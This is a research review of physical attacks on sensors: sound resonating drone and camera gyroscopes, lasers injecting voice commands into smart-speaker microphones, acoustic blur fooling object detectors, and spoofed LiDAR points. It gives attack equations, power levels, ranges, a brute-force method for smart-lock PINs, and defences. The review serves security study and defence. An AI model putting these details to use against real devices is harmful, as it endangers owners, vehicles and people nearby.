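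Drift still forced the attacker to retune every minute or two. Tu and colleagues automated the retuning with an Android app that read the phone's gyroscope and played ultrasound through its speaker. The app turned the heading in Google Maps through more than a full circle in 32 seconds, then back again. An outside attacker can't read the gyroscope directly, so *Towards Adversarial Process Control on Inertial Sensor Systems* (2023) describes software that observes a device's physical behaviour and computes the attack signal from it.

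### Distance, loudness and unwanted axes

In the 2018 tests, a small robot reacted to sound from 7.8 metres away, slightly beyond the longest range in the review by Xiao and colleagues. Several devices, including a Google Pixel phone, reacted only within half a metre. Tu and colleagues estimated that an attacker could control a device from only about half the maximum reaction distance with Side-Swing and a third with Switching.

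Louder equipment should extend the range. Son and colleagues found that their drone crashed at about 108.5 decibels, which their speaker could deliver from 17 centimetres. Sound loses about 6 decibels with each doubling of distance, so they calculated that a source producing 140 decibels at 1 metre would work from 37.6 metres. They did not test this, and the calculation leaves out absorption by air, which is stronger for ultrasound. Many gyroscopes resonate above 20 kHz, and an attack at those frequencies is inaudible but harder from far away. Lasers can also make a gyroscope vibrate, but Zhang and colleagues note that this has worked only in the laboratory.

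A moving target is harder to hit with sound, and a scooter's rider may unknowingly counteract the false signal. Gao and colleagues (2022) point out that sound aimed at one axis of a motion sensor also disturbs the others, so an attacker trying to turn a drone may tip it over instead.

Researchers at Michigan and the University of Arizona avoided this problem by attacking the separate gyroscope in the motorised mount that keeps a drone's camera level. In *Banshee*, Li, Brewington and colleagues (2026) tried to make the drone's tracking software follow the wrong person. When the camera began to turn the wrong way, they shifted the phase of the sound by half a cycle to reverse the turn. In simulation, the software switched to the wrong target in 75.0% of trials and either switched or lost its target in 93.6%.

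Their physical tests had success rates of 79.1% for switching and 95.5% for either outcome, but most of the tests were done on a bench. Against the built-in tracker of a commercial drone hovering at about 5 metres, the rates were 60% and 80%. For those flights, the researchers had attached a vibrating transducer and a motion sensor to the camera mount, which a real attacker could do only with access to the drone. The contactless bench tests used a speaker about 10 centimetres away at roughly 110 decibels, much like the KAIST and Michigan experiments of a decade earlier.

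### Why drones crash, and the newest defences

In *Un-Rocking Drones*, Jeong, Kim and colleagues (2023) re-examined why resonance makes a drone crash. They fed false readings into a flight simulator, and in most software-only runs the simulated drone stayed in the air. Its digital filter weakened signals above 30 Hz, and its controller responded only to those below about 5 Hz. When they ran the same flight software on a real control board connected to the simulator, the simulated drone crashed every time.

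The difference arose because the simulated drone took a sample exactly every 4 milliseconds, whereas the intervals on the real board varied by about 0.46 milliseconds (one standard deviation). With perfect timing, a 5,100 Hz tone sampled 250 times a second appears only at 100 Hz, where the filter can remove it. Irregular timing spreads the tone over all frequencies from 0 to 125 Hz, including the low ones that the controller acts on. Randomised sampling, which makes the timing irregular on purpose, may prevent an attacker from steering the drone, but Jeong and colleagues conclude that it makes the drone easier to crash. Tu and colleagues had also objected that small errors from the random delays could add up over time. They suggested changing the sampling rate during operation so that an attacker could not predict the alias.

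Padding avoids these side effects. Tu and colleagues cite tests in which 12 millimetres of metal-fibre cloth around a gyroscope reduced the noise by 65% to 90%. But padding takes up space and can trap heat, and an attacker could offset even a 90% reduction with a sound source 20 decibels louder.

Jeong and colleagues instead treat the false signal as noise and remove it with a denoising autoencoder, a neural network that learns to reconstruct clean data from corrupted data. This lets the drone keep flying during an attack and requires no unaffected sensor for comparison. *Sensor Defense In-Software (SDI)* (2019) describes how an attacker with full control of the readings can evade software that only looks for anomalies by replaying genuine earlier readings, which don't look abnormal.

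Other recent proposals compare the readings with a model of how the drone should move (VIMU and MARS, both 2025), estimate motion from several sensors (Gyro-Mag, 2025), or add special hardware to detect the sound (ADC-Bank, 2024). Li and colleagues argue that none of these suits the camera mounts they attacked, which make large, fast movements and have to correct them immediately. They see more promise in checking the gyroscope against the motion visible in the camera's pictures. This check needs only software, but an attacker who can also manipulate the pictures could defeat it.

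## How can a laser give a voice assistant commands?

Many microphones respond to light as well as sound. In *Light Commands*, Sugawara and colleagues aimed a laser at the small hole where sound enters a smart speaker and varied the beam's brightness in the pattern of speech. The speaker reacted as if someone had spoken to it. The researchers published the finding in November 2019, after notifying the companies concerned. An award from Mcity, Michigan's centre for research on automated vehicles, helped fund the work.

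### Speech carried by light

Most phones and smart speakers have MEMS microphones, which contain microscopic moving parts. Sound bends a thin membrane called the diaphragm, and a chip in the same package turns the movement into a voltage, much as in an accelerometer.

The brightness of a laser diode depends on the current through it. To send a pure tone, Sugawara and colleagues varied the current like this:

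I(t) = I_DC + (I_pp / 2) sin(2πft)

Here I_DC is a steady current that sets the average brightness, I_pp is the difference between the highest and lowest current, and f is the frequency of the tone. The steady current is necessary because a sound wave swings above and below normal air pressure, but brightness cannot go below zero. The diode also emits laser light only above a threshold current, so the wave is distorted if the current dips below it. Doubling I_pp roughly doubles the signal at the microphone. To send speech, the attacker replaces the sine wave with the waveform of a recording.

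When the researchers sent a 1,000 Hz tone by laser, the microphone's output was a clean 1,000 Hz wave. Red and blue lasers both worked over the full range of human hearing, from 20 Hz to 20 kHz. Unlike the sound attacks on accelerometers, a laser attack needs no aliasing or clipping, because the beam already flickers at the frequencies of speech.

### The chip and the diaphragm

To find the cause, the researchers opened a microphone and aimed a spot of light 0.2 millimetres wide at its parts. Light on the chip produced the strongest signal, and less than 0.1 milliwatts (mW) drove the output to its limit. This is the photoelectric effect, in which light frees electric charges in a semiconductor. The amplifier processes the resulting current like a signal from the diaphragm. After the researchers covered the chip with opaque epoxy, light aimed at it had no effect, but light aimed at the diaphragm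 still produced a signal. They suspected that this signal came from the photoacoustic effect, in which flickering light makes a material vibrate. Alexander Graham Bell discovered the effect in 1880.

Many manufacturers already cover the chip with opaque epoxy, which would be good protection if the photoelectric effect were the main cause. In *Why Lasers Inject Perceived Sound Into MEMS Microphones* (2021), Cyr, Sugawara and Fu tested four commercial models with this epoxy. They varied three conditions that should influence the two effects differently.

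The researchers first varied the frequency of the signal. The photoacoustic effect should be stronger at low frequencies and peak where the diaphragm resonates, while the photoelectric effect should be about equally strong at all frequencies. All four microphone models showed the stronger low-frequency response and the peak when light hit the diaphragm, and three responded nearly evenly across frequencies when it hit the exposed chip.

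The second condition was the light's colour. A diaphragm absorbs more blue light than red, but red light has more photons per watt and so should free more charges. Two microphone models responded more strongly to bluer light, one responded about equally to all colours, and the fourth showed no clear pattern.

Finally, they pumped out most of the air, which should not affect a current in a chip. The signal weakened in three models and strengthened in the fourth, probably because its diaphragm vibrated more freely with less air around it.

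Cyr and colleagues concluded that photoacoustic effects dominated and that epoxy alone was not enough. The evidence on colour was mixed, though, and they had used only visible light. Cyr, Sumaria and colleagues (2025), in *How Lasers Exploit Photoacoustic and Photoelectric Phenomena to Inject Signals*, extended the tests to infrared light and eight microphones. They described the output voltage as a sum of three contributions:

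V ≈ G_w (w_bend + w_air) + G_φ I_φ

The first, w_bend, is the distance the diaphragm moves because its materials expand unequally when light heats them. The second, w_air, is the distance it moves because the hot diaphragm warms the air beside it, which expands and pushes on it. I_φ is the current that light causes in the chip, and the two factors G convert movement and current into voltage.

The researchers separated the three effects with a 1,470-nanometre infrared laser, whose photons have too little energy to free charges in silicon, so any signal it caused had to come from heat. They removed most of the air, which left mainly the effect of the bending, then let the air back in to see how much the warm air added. They then repeated the test with shorter wavelengths to see what the current in the chip added.

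Under blue light, the colour used in most of the *Light Commands* experiments, warm air contributed the most in seven of the eight microphones. Under infrared light of 904 nanometres, the current in the chip dominated in six of them and was 2 to 100 times as strong as the heat effects. This light passes through a thin silicon diaphragm and gets around or through the epoxy. In two models the current was so large that the microphone stopped working until a few seconds after the laser was turned off. So the 2021 conclusion holds for blue light but not for near-infrared light, and a designer has to protect both the diaphragm and the chip.

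### Four commands, seventeen devices

Sugawara and colleagues tested 17 devices with Alexa, Siri, Google Assistant or Facebook's Portal assistant. They used four commands, which asked the time, set the volume to zero, bought a laser pointer and opened the garage door. A device counted as vulnerable at a given power and distance only if it recognised all four commands three times in a row. This test is strict, because a device that recognised 90% of attempts would pass only about 28% of the time. The researchers counted a command as successful if the device recognised the words, whether or not it then carried out the command.

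The researchers measured the minimum power at a distance of 30 centimetres, using motorised mirrors to aim the beam precisely. For the range tests, they aimed by hand along a 50-metre corridor with a 60 mW laser and a 110-metre corridor with a 5 mW laser. In the United States, 5 mW is the legal limit for consumer laser pointers. A plus sign in the table means the attack still worked at the end of the corridor, and a dash means they did not test the device because it needed more than 5 mW.

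| Device | Minimum power (mW) | Range at 60 mW (m) | Range at 5 mW (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Home | 0.5 | 50+ | 110+ |
| Facebook Portal Mini, using Alexa | 1 | 50+ | 40 |
| EcoBee 4 thermostat | 1.7 | 50+ | 70 |
| Amazon Echo Plus, first generation | 2.4 | 50+ | 110+ |
| Google Home Mini | 16 | 20 | – |
| iPhone XR | 21 | 10 | – |
| Samsung Galaxy S9 | 60 | 5 | – |

These figures come from the published paper. The project's website, Light Commands, lists 18 mW and 5 metres for the Portal Mini, which would make it far less vulnerable.

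The 110-metre result applies to two smart speakers, and the phones were much harder to attack. The attack also failed abruptly beyond a certain distance. A Google Home Mini recognised 39 of 40 commands at 20 metres, 27 of 40 at 25 metres and none at 27 metres.

In the corridors, the researchers had turned the devices so that their microphones faced the laser. For a more realistic test, they stood a Google Home upright by a fourth-floor window, with its microphones pointing at the ceiling. A 5 mW beam from a bell tower 75 metres away delivered commands through the closed double-glazed window, although wind made the beam wobble. The researchers ran the test at night for safety and chose the device's position themselves.

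An infrared beam is invisible to the victim, but the researchers tested one only at 30 centimetres because of the danger to eyes. The wide beam of a 1-watt laser flashlight did not need precise aiming and worked from about 10 metres.

### Longer range than ultrasound

Researchers already knew how to give voice assistants commands that people cannot hear. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *DolphinAttack*, did it at Zhejiang University with ultrasound. They used a tone above 20 kHz, with frequency f_c, and varied its loudness in the pattern of the speech m(t):

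s_in = (1 + m(t)) cos(2πf_c t)

This signal contains no audible frequencies, and a perfect microphone followed by a filter would remove it. Real microphones, however, add a small squared term to their response, like the one that produced false temperatures in a thermocouple:

s_out = A s_in + B s_in²

Squaring the cosine gives a constant part and a part at twice the frequency. The filter removes everything near f_c and 2f_c, which leaves

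B/2 + B m(t) + (B/2) m(t)²

The middle term is the original speech, and the last term is distortion that the speech recogniser must tolerate. Zhang and colleagues tested 16 devices and seven speech recognition systems. They started a video call on an iPhone and changed the navigation in an Audi.

Sugawara and colleagues put the range of this attack at no more than 175 centimetres. In *Inaudible Voice Commands* (2017), Song and Mittal reached an Android phone from 3 metres on every attempt and an Amazon Echo from 2 metres on 80% of attempts. More power extends the range but also makes the attacker's loudspeaker produce audible speech, because the loudspeaker has a squared term too. Another team spread the signal over 61 loudspeakers to reduce this leakage and reached 7.62 metres, the record when *Light Commands* appeared. A later version of the Zhejiang attack reached 19.8 metres, according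 to *MetaGuardian* (Ning, Wang and Tang, 2025).

The laser attack still worked at 110 metres, where the corridor ended. That distance was more than 14 times the record at the time. Light also passes through windows that block much of the ultrasound. But the laser must be aimed carefully and have a clear path to the microphone, so a speaker on a window sill is a much easier target than a phone that someone is carrying.

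### Why a voice could open a door

The speech recogniser worked correctly throughout these attacks. It received a signal that contained the words "open the garage door" and transcribed them. The attackers did not need an adversarial example, and even a perfect recogniser would not have stopped them. The faults were in the microphone, which responded to light as if it were sound, and in the system behind it, which treated anyone who could speak to the device as authorised to use it.

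The second weakness is that the device accepts commands from any voice it picks up. Sugawara and colleagues describe this as security by proximity, because it relies on walls and locked doors to keep strangers out of earshot. A burglar could exploit it without a laser by shouting through an open window. A laser would let the burglar do the same through a closed window without the neighbours hearing.

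Smart speakers at the time recognised individual voices only if the owner turned the feature on, and they used it mainly to personalise answers. Google Home and Alexa speakers stopped unfamiliar voices from making purchases but let them unlock doors. Phones were stricter, but they checked only the wake words, such as "Hey Siri", and accepted the rest of the command in any voice. The researchers trained four phones and tablets to recognise one woman's voice. For each device, they found a voice in an online text-to-speech service whose wake words the device accepted.

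Some products asked for a spoken PIN. Alexa allowed three wrong attempts before the user had to confirm in an app, but Google left the PIN check to the makers of the connected products. One popular smart lock set no limit on wrong attempts. The researchers' program tried codes one after another, at 13 seconds each, until it reached the right one and the door unlocked. Finding a four-digit PIN this way would take at most 36 hours. Voice-controlled garage doors often had no PIN at all.

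The attack reached the vehicles in the study through their owners' accounts, not their sensors. When a Tesla Model S was linked to Google Assistant through unofficial software, voice commands could locate the car, open its doors and trunk, and control charging without a PIN. They could not start it unless the key was nearby. Ford's own software required a PIN to unlock and start the car but did not limit the number of attempts. A thief who started the car still could not have driven it away, because the engine stopped as soon as someone shifted out of park. Better PIN checks would have protected these cars and locks without any change to the microphone.

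### Comparing several microphones

Every device in the 2019 tests had more than one microphone, but shining a laser at just one of them was enough to give a command. A real voice reaches all the microphones, so Sugawara and colleagues suggested that devices compare them and ignore a command that only one has picked up. They warned that several lasers or a wide beam might get around this check.

Shi, He and colleagues (2024) showed in *Laser-Based Command Injection Attacks on Voice-Controlled Microphone Arrays* that several lasers can give a voice assistant commands. They attacked 29 models of speakers, phones, earphones, cars and other products, all successfully. Eighteen models responded only when light hit several microphones at once. One speaker with six microphones carried out commands when lasers hit at least five of them, or four next to each other. When lasers hit only three, or four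 that were spread out, the speaker woke up but did not carry out the command.

Some devices also work out where the speaker is by comparing when the sound reaches each microphone. Sound takes about 0.15 milliseconds to travel 5 centimetres, whereas light reaches all the microphones at practically the same moment. Shi and colleagues used a separate laser for each microphone and delayed the signals slightly to imitate a voice coming from a place the device would accept. They opened a window of a Tesla Model Y this way, aiming the lasers from outside the car at the microphones inside it. This attack was more direct than the one in 2019, because the car's own microphones picked up the command.

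Comparing the signals from a device's microphones still makes the attack harder. Shi and colleagues needed more than 400 mW of laser power, at around 2 metres in most of the tests for which they give a distance. When they mounted the lasers on a drone to reach a speaker inside a building, the drone had to come within about 2.5 metres. They suggest that manufacturers had strengthened their products after 2019, because even some models from the earlier study now needed this much power. That is possible, but the two teams also used different optics and encoded speech in the beam differently, which could also explain the change. A software update also cannot change the microphones in speakers already sold.

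### Blocking the light

A barrier in front of the microphone can block light while sound travels around it. In the 2021 tests, the one microphone model without a direct line of sight from its opening to the centre of its diaphragm gave a signal about ten times weaker than the others. An attacker can compensate with a stronger laser, and the Light Commands website says a powerful beam might burn through a cover. Sugawara and colleagues had expected the thick fabric of Apple's HomePod to protect it, but Shi and colleagues successfully attacked the first-generation model.

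In some phones, sound reaches the microphone through an L-shaped channel, which should keep light out. Shi and colleagues could still attack such phones, and one manufacturer confirmed the result. The researchers think the channel walls reflect some of the light and also produce sound when the laser strikes them. They propose lining the channel with light-absorbing material and adding a coloured filter.

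Their own measurements give reasons to doubt the filter. They placed 12 coloured plastic sheets in front of a blue laser, and six blocked the commands. They concluded that a filter with no blue in its colour would work, but a yellow sheet with no blue still let some commands through. They also attacked successfully with infrared light, which a filter chosen to stop blue light may not block.

Their explanation of the cause also conflicts with the 2025 study. They ruled out the photoelectric effect because a light sensor and a microphone responded differently to the same laser. But a mixture of effects in the microphone would also explain the difference, and Cyr and colleagues measured each effect's contribution separately. In the 2025 study, Cyr and colleagues recommend blocking a wide range of wavelengths, including infrared, and covering the chip more completely. They acknowledge that anything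 that blocks light tends to block some sound too.

Ning and colleagues built an opaque cover that fits over a device's microphone, with narrow channels for sound and cavities that weaken ultrasound between 16 and 40 kHz. On nine phones and speakers, it stopped every ultrasonic attack at the maximum distances reported in earlier studies, and more than 93% at half a metre. They also shone a 60 mW laser pointer at the cover from five angles and found that no light reached a sensor behind it. They did not send spoken commands by laser, and 60 mW is far below the power that Shi and colleagues used. The cover is bulky and can interfere with devices that use ultrasound to detect people or gestures.

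### Asking a question, or spotting the attack

A device could ask a simple random question before it obeys. An attacker outside a closed window would probably not hear the question, and a prepared recording could not answer it. The attack on microphone arrays does not weaken this defence, because it does not help the attacker hear the question. However, someone with the right equipment could hear the room from the window's vibrations. Few people want to answer a question every time they turn on a light, but asking only before unlocking a door or starting a car would be less of a nuisance.

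Software might also recognise the traces that a laser leaves in the signal. Cyr, Sugawara and Fu suggested looking for the unusually strong low frequencies that the photoacoustic effect produces. *Protecting Voice-Controlled Devices against LASER Injection Attacks* (Ali, Khuttan and colleagues, 2023) presents a detector based on such traces. A light or temperature sensor inside the microphone could detect the laser more directly.

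Similar detectors for ultrasonic commands have not worked consistently across devices. When Ning and colleagues tested one on several phones, one of the three features it measures differed by 81% between devices, and on some phones the detector accepted the attack as real speech. *A Portable and Stealthy Inaudible Voice Attack Based on Acoustic Metamaterials* (2025) also reports that these detectors are sensitive to differences between microphones. It adds that they respond to an attack by switching off the voice assistant, which stops the owner from using it too.

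Products have changed since most of these tests. The newest phone that Shi and colleagues attacked was the iPhone 15, released in 2023. Ning and colleagues tested sound attacks on an iPhone 16 Pro and a fifth-generation Echo Dot, but tested the laser only on the cover. Neither study establishes whether voice assistants sold in 2025 and 2026 still accept laser commands, or whether they require better proof of identity before opening a door.

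## How can sound change what a camera-based detector sees?

Sound can cause false readings in the motion sensors that many cameras contain. To prevent blur when a camera shakes, a gyroscope and an accelerometer measure the movement, and a stabiliser moves the lens or the image sensor the opposite way. In *Poltergeist*, the 2021 study led from Zhejiang University with Kevin Fu at Michigan, Ji and colleagues used sound at a resonant frequency to make these sensors register movement that did not happen. The stabiliser then corrected for the false movement and blurred a picture that would have been sharp.

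The picture goes to an object detector, a neural network that draws a box around each object, labels it and gives a confidence score between 0 and 1. Unlike the laser attack on voice assistants, this attack works only if the network makes a mistake.

Ji and colleagues first checked whether blur could cause such mistakes by applying Photoshop's blur filters to road pictures. YOLO V3, a widely used detector, found a car in a sharp picture with a confidence of 0.997. A slight horizontal blur lowered this to 0.919, and with a medium blur the detector no longer found the car. In another picture, a slight blur made it report a person where it had found nothing. *Watch out! Motion is Blurring the Vision of Your Deep Neural Networks* (2020) had already shown that blur has this effect when someone edits the image directly. Ji and colleagues added a way to cause the blur from outside the camera.

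### Choosing a blur

The attacker can choose the direction and extent of the blur by choosing the false sensor readings. A camera can move along three axes and turn about three. Ji and colleagues used four of these six movements and left out the two turns that would bring new scenery into the frame. The four produce three types of blur:

linear: L = f a T² / 2u

radial: p = a_z T² / 2u

rotational: β = ωT

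Here T is the exposure time, f the focal length and u the distance to the object. The false acceleration is a if it is sideways or vertical, and a_z if it is along the line of sight. The false roll rate is ω. The first formula holds because an object accelerating from rest travels aT²/2 in time T, and the lens multiplies that distance by f/u. In radial blur, each point moves towards or away from the centre of the picture by p times its distance from it. In rotational blur, the whole picture turns through the angle β.

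A false roll of 0.5 radians per second during an exposure of 1/30 of a second turns the picture by about 1 degree. A point 500 pixels from the centre of rotation then smears over about 8 pixels. False acceleration blurs distant objects much less. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels and the same exposure, a false acceleration of 1 g shifts the image of an object 20 metres away by about 0.3 pixels. By this model, an attacker who wants to blur the road ahead would do better to target the gyroscope than the accelerometer.

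To simulate the result, the researchers averaged the pixels that pass each point during the exposure:

B(i, j) = [X(i + x₀, j + y₀) + … + X(i + xₙ, j + yₙ)] / (n + 1)

X is the sharp picture, B the blurred one, and the pairs (x, y) trace the path of the false movement.

The attacker then has to find a blur that causes the desired mistake. Ji and colleagues assumed a black-box attack in which the attacker sees the detector's labels and confidences. To hide an object, they minimised

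w₁ S_B S_C + w₂ ‖Δ‖

S_B is the detector's confidence in the box and S_C is its confidence in the label. The detector reports an object only if their product exceeds a threshold. Δ is the change to the picture, so the second term favours slighter blurs, which need less false movement. The weights w₁ and w₂ balance the two terms, and upper limits on the false readings represent what sound can achieve. When the goal is to create an object, the score instead rewards confidence in the chosen label and penalises overlap with existing objects. When the goal is to alter an object, it rewards overlap with the original.

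The researchers searched for a good combination of the four readings with Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results so far to estimate how the score depends on the readings and then picks the next combination to try. The attacker then produces the chosen readings with the output biasing method from *WALNUT*.

### Results with simulated blur

Ji and colleagues selected 200 images from each of two public driving datasets, BDD100K and KITTI. They tested YOLO V3, V4 and V5, Faster R-CNN and the camera-based detector in Baidu Apollo. They looked at people, cars, trucks, buses, traffic lights and stop signs, although Apollo's detector does not report the last two. The table gives the range across detectors and datasets for simulated blur, and the average across four scenes for a later test on a phone.

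| Goal | Simulated, any label | Simulated, one chosen label | Phone in a moving car, one chosen label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide an object | 100% | – | 98.3% |
| Create an object | 69.5–97.9% | 16.6–46.2% | 43.7% |
| Alter an object | 67.0–99.6% | 16.6–34.1% | 43.1% |

Hiding objects was easiest, as expected, since blur removes information. Making the detector report a particular object was much harder, and the results varied widely between objects. Attempts to make it report a nonexistent car succeeded in 57.5% to 90.5% of pictures. For a stop sign, the rate was at most 5.5% with the three YOLO detectors and 16.5% with Faster R-CNN.

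The phantom stop sign became a popular example of the attack, but it was the hardest object to create in the experiments. In *There are ghosts in your machine*, a Northeastern University article about Fu's work, Fu says the attack could make a driverless car see one. Fu also says that making a car drive on through a hidden object would depend on much else, including the rest of the car's software.

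The simulation also assumed an ideal stabiliser, whose movement is always equal and opposite to the one the sensors report. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that real stabilisers can be more complicated.

### A phone in a moving car

For the physical test, the researchers mounted a Samsung S20 phone in an Audi Q3 and placed an ultrasonic speaker about 10 centimetres from it. They drove through a city at an average of 20 to 30 km/h. In each of four scenes, they took a clear picture, sent it to a server that searched for a suitable blur, and then played the sound. Once the sound stabilised, they recorded five seconds of video and later ran Faster R-CNN on its 150 frames.

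Hiding a person or a car succeeded in 95.2% to 100% of frames. Creating an object succeeded in 43.7% of frames on average, ranging from 17.1% for a truck on a city street to 75.7% for a bus at a crossroads. Altering an object averaged 43.1%, ranging from 15.0% for turning a traffic light into a person to 81.4% for turning a car into a bus. Each of these figures comes from a single video, so the averages are little evidence of what would happen in a new scene. The averages for creating and altering are higher than most of the simulated rates for a chosen label, but they are not comparable because the researchers set one goal per scene on the road, whereas the simulation tried every label.

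They also found that ten watts was enough to produce a false gyroscope reading of 0.5 radians per second from further away, at 1.1 metres. They did not report how often a detector failed at that distance, and did not attack a camera built into a self-driving vehicle.

A later experiment from the same laboratory casts doubt on how easily blur alone hides an object. *TPatch* (Zhu, Ji and colleagues, 2024) used sound to blur a phone's view of an ordinary stop sign. Even in the most successful 150-frame run, the detector missed the sign in only 3.3% of frames. The earlier team had tuned each blur to the scene, while *TPatch* used a fixed blur, which probably explains much of the difference. If so, the earlier study's high rate of hiding objects depends on the attacker having a recent picture of the scene from the camera's position and time to search for an effective blur.

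### AMpLe attacks

Ji and colleagues presented their work as the first example of a class of attacks they named AMpLe, for injecting physics into adversarial machine learning. An AMpLe attack needs hardware that lets a physical signal change a sensor's output, and a learned model that makes errors on some output the attacker can produce. *Poltergeist* meets both conditions because sound changes the motion sensor's output and the resulting blur can cause the detector to make errors. The researchers expected similar attacks to be possible with other signals, such as radio waves, magnetic fields and heat.

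Cao and colleagues had already used the idea in 2019, before it had a name, when they combined laser pulses with an optimised attack on Apollo's neural network. The laser commands to voice assistants fit the term less well, because the speech recogniser worked correctly. The term is still useful to defenders because it implies that they can stop such an attack either at the sensor or in the model.

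Zhu and colleagues took the combination further with a printed pattern that fools a detector only when sound blurs the camera's image in a particular way. Other cars can pass the pattern unaffected. This also solves a practical problem with *Poltergeist*. A search might find blurs that a real camera cannot produce because, for example, sound may disturb two axes of a phone's gyroscope together. Zhu and colleagues therefore measured a blur that sound could easily produce and designed the pattern for it.

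To keep the blur steady despite drift in the sensor's clock, the researchers shifted the tone's frequency so that the false movement completed a full swing during each exposure. The camera then traces much the same path in every frame, no matter where in the swing the exposure starts.

The researchers mounted phones on a small self-driving test vehicle and drove it towards the pattern on closed roads, mostly at 5 km/h. When they designed the pattern for the detector being tested, it hid a stop sign in every frame of the best 150-frame run and made the detector report one that wasn't there in 86.4%. With detectors the pattern wasn't designed for, the averages were 98.3% and 64.2%. These figures cover only the best stretch of each drive, so the rates for whole drives would be lower.

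Cheng and colleagues extended *Poltergeist* in their 2024 journal paper. The conference version had tested the attack on five object detectors, including Apollo. The journal paper adds UFLD and LaneAF, two programs that find lane markings, and reports that the attack was effective against both. Errors in detecting lane markings could affect a car's steering, whereas false or missing objects mainly affect when it brakes.

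### Sound from further away

Zhu and colleagues tested three positions for the sound source. A transducer 5 centimetres from the camera needed 0.08 watts, an array on a following car 1 metre away needed 7 watts, and a roadside array 30 centimetres square reached 6 metres with 40 watts. At 7 metres, success in the best 50 frames fell to 70% for hiding objects and 48% for creating false ones. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *L-HAWK* that few attackers would carry such a conspicuous device so close to a moving car. They instead triggered a printed pattern by aiming a laser at the camera, and report an average success rate of 91.9% at 50 metres. Their attack puts coloured stripes in the image and does not require the camera to have a stabiliser.

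Lower frequencies fade less in air than ultrasound. In *Giving AI a Headache* (June 2026), Villavicencio-Garduño, Eren and colleagues investigated sound of up to 200 Hz at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The sound shook the camera itself, a Logitech webcam. The webcam had no stabiliser, so the attack did not depend on false sensor readings. They suspect that its light, movable autofocus lens made it sensitive.

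The researchers showed the webcam 100 pictures on a monitor and ran the detector YOLOv11 on the video. The detection rate fell by nearly 10% with sound at 20 to 30 Hz and at roughly 155 to 180 Hz, a much weaker effect than in *Poltergeist*. They had fixed the camera rigidly to the speaker, so the vibration reached it through solid material, and the experiment does not show that the sound would work through air at any distance. Low-frequency sound is also hard to aim. At 25 Hz the wavelength is about 14 metres, so a portable speaker would send the sound in all directions.

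A laser could instead create the sound close to the target. In *WIP*, a work in progress, Shamsi, Chandrasekar, Fu and colleagues (2024), including Michigan researchers and a Boeing engineer, used laser pulses to heat air or plastic so suddenly that it gave off sound. This changed a gyroscope's readings by about 3 radians per second, 300 times the background noise. On a complete drone, however, only a beam focused directly on the target visibly blurred the camera's picture, and a focused beam can quickly burn a hole. The lens focused the beam just 7 centimetres away, so the hoped-for long range has not been demonstrated.

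Shamsi and colleagues then applied blur measured from the drone's camera to existing pictures, which lowered the average precision of the detector YOLOv8 by 41.1%. Two much larger detectors lost less precision, but they were tested on different pictures, so the detectors' size may not be the reason.

### Vehicle cameras and consecutive frames

The attack in *Poltergeist* needs a camera whose stabiliser relies on a motion sensor. Ji and colleagues write that such stabilisers are common in autonomous vehicles, but they cite a Honeywell page on inertial measurement units, which is weak evidence about cameras. A talk description from AutoSens, an industry conference, presents optical stabilisation with microscopic moving parts as an innovative application for car cameras, which suggests it was not yet standard. None of these studies counted how many vehicle cameras have a vulnerable stabiliser,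 and Ji and colleagues conclude that it is unclear which products are at risk. Their attack would not work on a fixed camera without a stabiliser, or on one that steadies the picture using only its pixels.

A vulnerable camera would still have to stay blurred long enough to affect tracking, and Ji and colleagues acknowledge that their method mainly targets single images. Their phone videos suggest that an object could stay hidden for five seconds. The software is less likely to track a phantom truck that appears in 17% of frames, unless those frames come close together.

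Li and colleagues argue that acoustic attacks on detection do not carry over to tracking. Their attack on drones worked by turning the camera so that objects jumped between frames, and it caused only minor blur in their simulations. *Out of Sight, Out of Track* (2026) does use acoustic blur against software that tracks several objects, but it simulates the vibration.

Speed makes a roadside attack harder. At 50 km/h, a car is within 6 metres of a roadside speaker for less than a second, or about 26 frames, even if the sound works both before and after the car passes. The car's motion also raises a 20 kHz tone by up to about 800 Hz as it approaches and lowers it as it leaves. Any shift the attacker fails to correct changes the frequency of the false movement by the same amount. Zhu and colleagues drove no faster than 15 km/h. A speaker inside the car avoids both problems, but someone has to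 hide one there or take control of one the car already has.

A car with several cameras is harder to attack. The Samsung S20 responded to sound at 20 kHz and the iPhone 7 at 27 kHz, so an attacker might need two tones for a car with two camera models. Identical cameras could respond to the same tone, but each films the road from a different angle, and a blur tuned to one view may not cause the same mistake in another. Even if every camera missed another car, a LiDAR or radar might still detect it.

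## How did laser pulses make Baidu Apollo see a car that was not there?

A laser pulse takes about 33 nanoseconds to reach an object 5 metres away and return to the LiDAR. Every extra nanosecond adds about 15 centimetres to the measured distance. The LiDAR combines this distance with the direction its laser was pointing to produce one point in the point cloud.

In the LiDARs that researchers first attacked, the receiver responded to any strong enough pulse of the right infrared wavelength that arrived while it was waiting for an echo, whether or not the LiDAR had sent it. An outside pulse that arrived 33 nanoseconds after the LiDAR fired therefore produced a point 5 metres away, even if nothing was there.

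The attacker moves this false point by changing the timing of the pulse. A change of a few nanoseconds moves the point nearer or further away. The Velodyne VLP-16, the unit used in the Michigan experiments, has 16 lasers at different vertical angles, which fire one after another as the unit spins. Delaying the attacker's pulse by a few microseconds makes it coincide with a different laser, which moves the point up or down, while delaying it by one full round of firing moves the point sideways. The receiver has to be facing roughly towards the attacker, so the false points appear only in a narrow sector around the attacker's position.

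### The first false points

In 2015, Petit, Stottelaar and colleagues described such an attack on another LiDAR, the ibeo LUX 3, in *Remote Attacks on Automated Vehicles Sensors*. Their equipment detected the LiDAR's pulses and sent back its own. A real wall stood 1 metre from the sensor, and the attack made copies of it appear at about 40, 50 and 70 metres. The LiDAR's built-in software classified the copies as large unknown objects and sometimes as cars. But it could not track them properly, and treated one fake wall as three different objects in less than half a second.

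An attacker who fires back as each lidar pulse arrives can't make a point appear closer than the attacking device, because the return pulse can't leave before the original gets there. Delays in the equipment make the point appear even further away. Petit and colleagues could not place an object closer than about 20 metres. They blamed a 64-nanosecond delay in their cables and circuits, although by the usual formula that accounts for only about 10 metres.

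Shin, Kim and colleagues at KAIST overcame this limit in *Illusion and Dazzle* (2017). The VLP-16 fires at regular intervals, so an attacker who detects one pulse can predict when a later one will leave and time the false echo to arrive just after it, as if from a very close object. The researchers placed their device 12 metres from the LiDAR and made points appear between the two.

Shin and colleagues could produce at most ten fake points, in a horizontal line 2 degrees wide, which at 55 metres is about 1.9 metres, almost the width of a car. They argued that a car at 60 miles per hour needs all 55 metres to brake, so it would have no time to check whether the points were real. But they did not run the points through driving software, and nobody yet knew whether it would treat ten points as an obstacle.

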